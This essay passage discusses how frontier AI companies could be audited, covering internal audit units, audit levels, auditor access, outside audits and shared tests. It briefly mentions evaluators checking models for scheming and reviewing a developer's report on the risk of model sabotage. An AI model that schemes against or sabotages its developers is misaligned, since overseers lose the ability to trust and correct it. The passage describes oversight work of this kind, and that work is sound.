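One alternative is an internal audit function like those in banks. Jonas Schuett argued for this in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). It could check risk controls for the board and give worried employees someone to approach. He also warned that senior managers could capture it.

The EU's code gives companies a reason to set up such a unit. Under its Commitment 8, someone must assure the board, or a similar independent body, that the company manages systemic risk adequately. Under the code, an internal audit function is one way of meeting this commitment, so *Can AI be Auditable?* overstates the rule when it describes internal audit as a requirement of the AI Act.

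In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues divide the work such a unit would do into three levels.

| Level | What auditors would ask | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Can the model help someone make a weapon, and do its safeguards hold? | Quickly | High |
| System | Would the company notice misuse or theft of the model, and could it respond? | Less quickly | Medium |
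| Governance | Who can stop a launch, and do they get the right information? | Slowly | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on the literature, not measurements, but the reasons for them are plausible. Attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and developers keep changing the models. Good testers are scarce, and their work can delay a release. A company changes its logging systems less often than its models, and its rules on who can stop a launch even less often. Auditing all three levels costs the most, but an audit at one level can expose a failure that an audit at another missed.

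This ordering is awkward for a standardised mandate. The management system cost the hiring firm more than the test of its finished product, but at a frontier company the test costs more. A law that required only a test of the model would mandate audits at the level where they cost the most and their results go out of date soonest.

But a company can't examine its governance instead of testing its models. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents but failed to fix known software flaws, which attackers exploited in 2017. Similarly, an AI company could have an excellent safety committee that receives reassuring reports about a model nobody has tested properly.

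### Staff, frequency and access

The company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues prefer a combination, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists when needed. Employees know the company and can work inside its security perimeter, but people outside the company may not believe their findings. A hired firm may look more independent, but the company has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may also want to sell it consulting services.

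Other industries normally audit high-risk areas once a year. That may be enough for governance, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so three newer models could be released before the next yearly audit. They suggest more frequent audits for the fastest-changing risks, quick six-to-eight-week reviews after unexpected events, and automated checks of records such as access logs. Auditing everything every quarter would take engineers and safety staff away from their own work.

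The hardest choice is how much access to give auditors. They can judge from policies and organisation charts what a company intends to do, but they need interviews and incident records to find out what it does. To check a model's abilities, they may need access to the model itself, which could do great harm if stolen. Gomez and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with measures such as secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. OpenAI, for example, gave the outside evaluator Apollo Research limited access to the internal reasoning of two models so that it could look for signs of scheming. If auditors can't see something, they should state how this limits their conclusions.

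### Why some people want outsiders

An internal audit function mainly serves the board, which also wants the company to keep up with its competitors. Supporters of mandatory outside audits argue that better internal controls therefore won't be enough. A company that delays a model it has doubts about falls behind competitors that don't delay theirs, so even directors with accurate information may decide to release it. An outside standard would bind every company at once, particularly if a regulator could block releases that didn't meet it.

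The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues. They want outsiders with deep access to confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. They define four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification designed to catch deliberate deception.

Some developers already let outside reviewers assess their work, but the reviewers see only what the developer shows them. Gomez and colleagues describe two reviews by the evaluation group METR. In one, METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether attackers could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to give it dangerous abilities, and made recommendations based only on the documentation. In the other, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and a completed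 checklist, and METR judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited, mostly without inspecting the most sensitive material itself.

Reviews like these can reveal a badly designed test or a weak argument, but they would not reliably expose a developer that gave false answers. They also cover little of what a company does. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that outside checks covered companies' governance, and found that the checks largely left out internal use of models before release.

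Outside audits have practical problems too. Few people are qualified to do them, and many evaluators depend on the developers for contracts and access. There is also no agreed standard to audit against, so for now an auditor may be able to confirm only that a company followed its own framework. Still, the cost should not be an obstacle. If 15 developers each released four models a year and every audit cost €1 million (an illustrative figure), the total would be €60 million a year.

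### One test for many developers

A common test can be introduced before a law requires it, at least for models that anyone can use. Buckley and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, as an existing example of automated assessment. Developers know what kind of ability it tests but don't see the test puzzles beforehand, so they can't easily train a model on them.

Buckley and colleagues would also let third parties, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, add their own results to any register that accepts them. A company choosing a model could then compare the developer's result with a third party's. It could also compare several developers' models on the same test, which it can hardly do from their separate safety reports.

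A high reasoning score doesn't show that a model is safe, and a model that reasons better may be more useful to an attacker. An outside organisation could instead give every model the same dangerous requests, but it would have to keep them secret from attackers as well as developers. To test a model that a developer keeps to itself, it would also need the developer's permission or a law that makes permission unnecessary.
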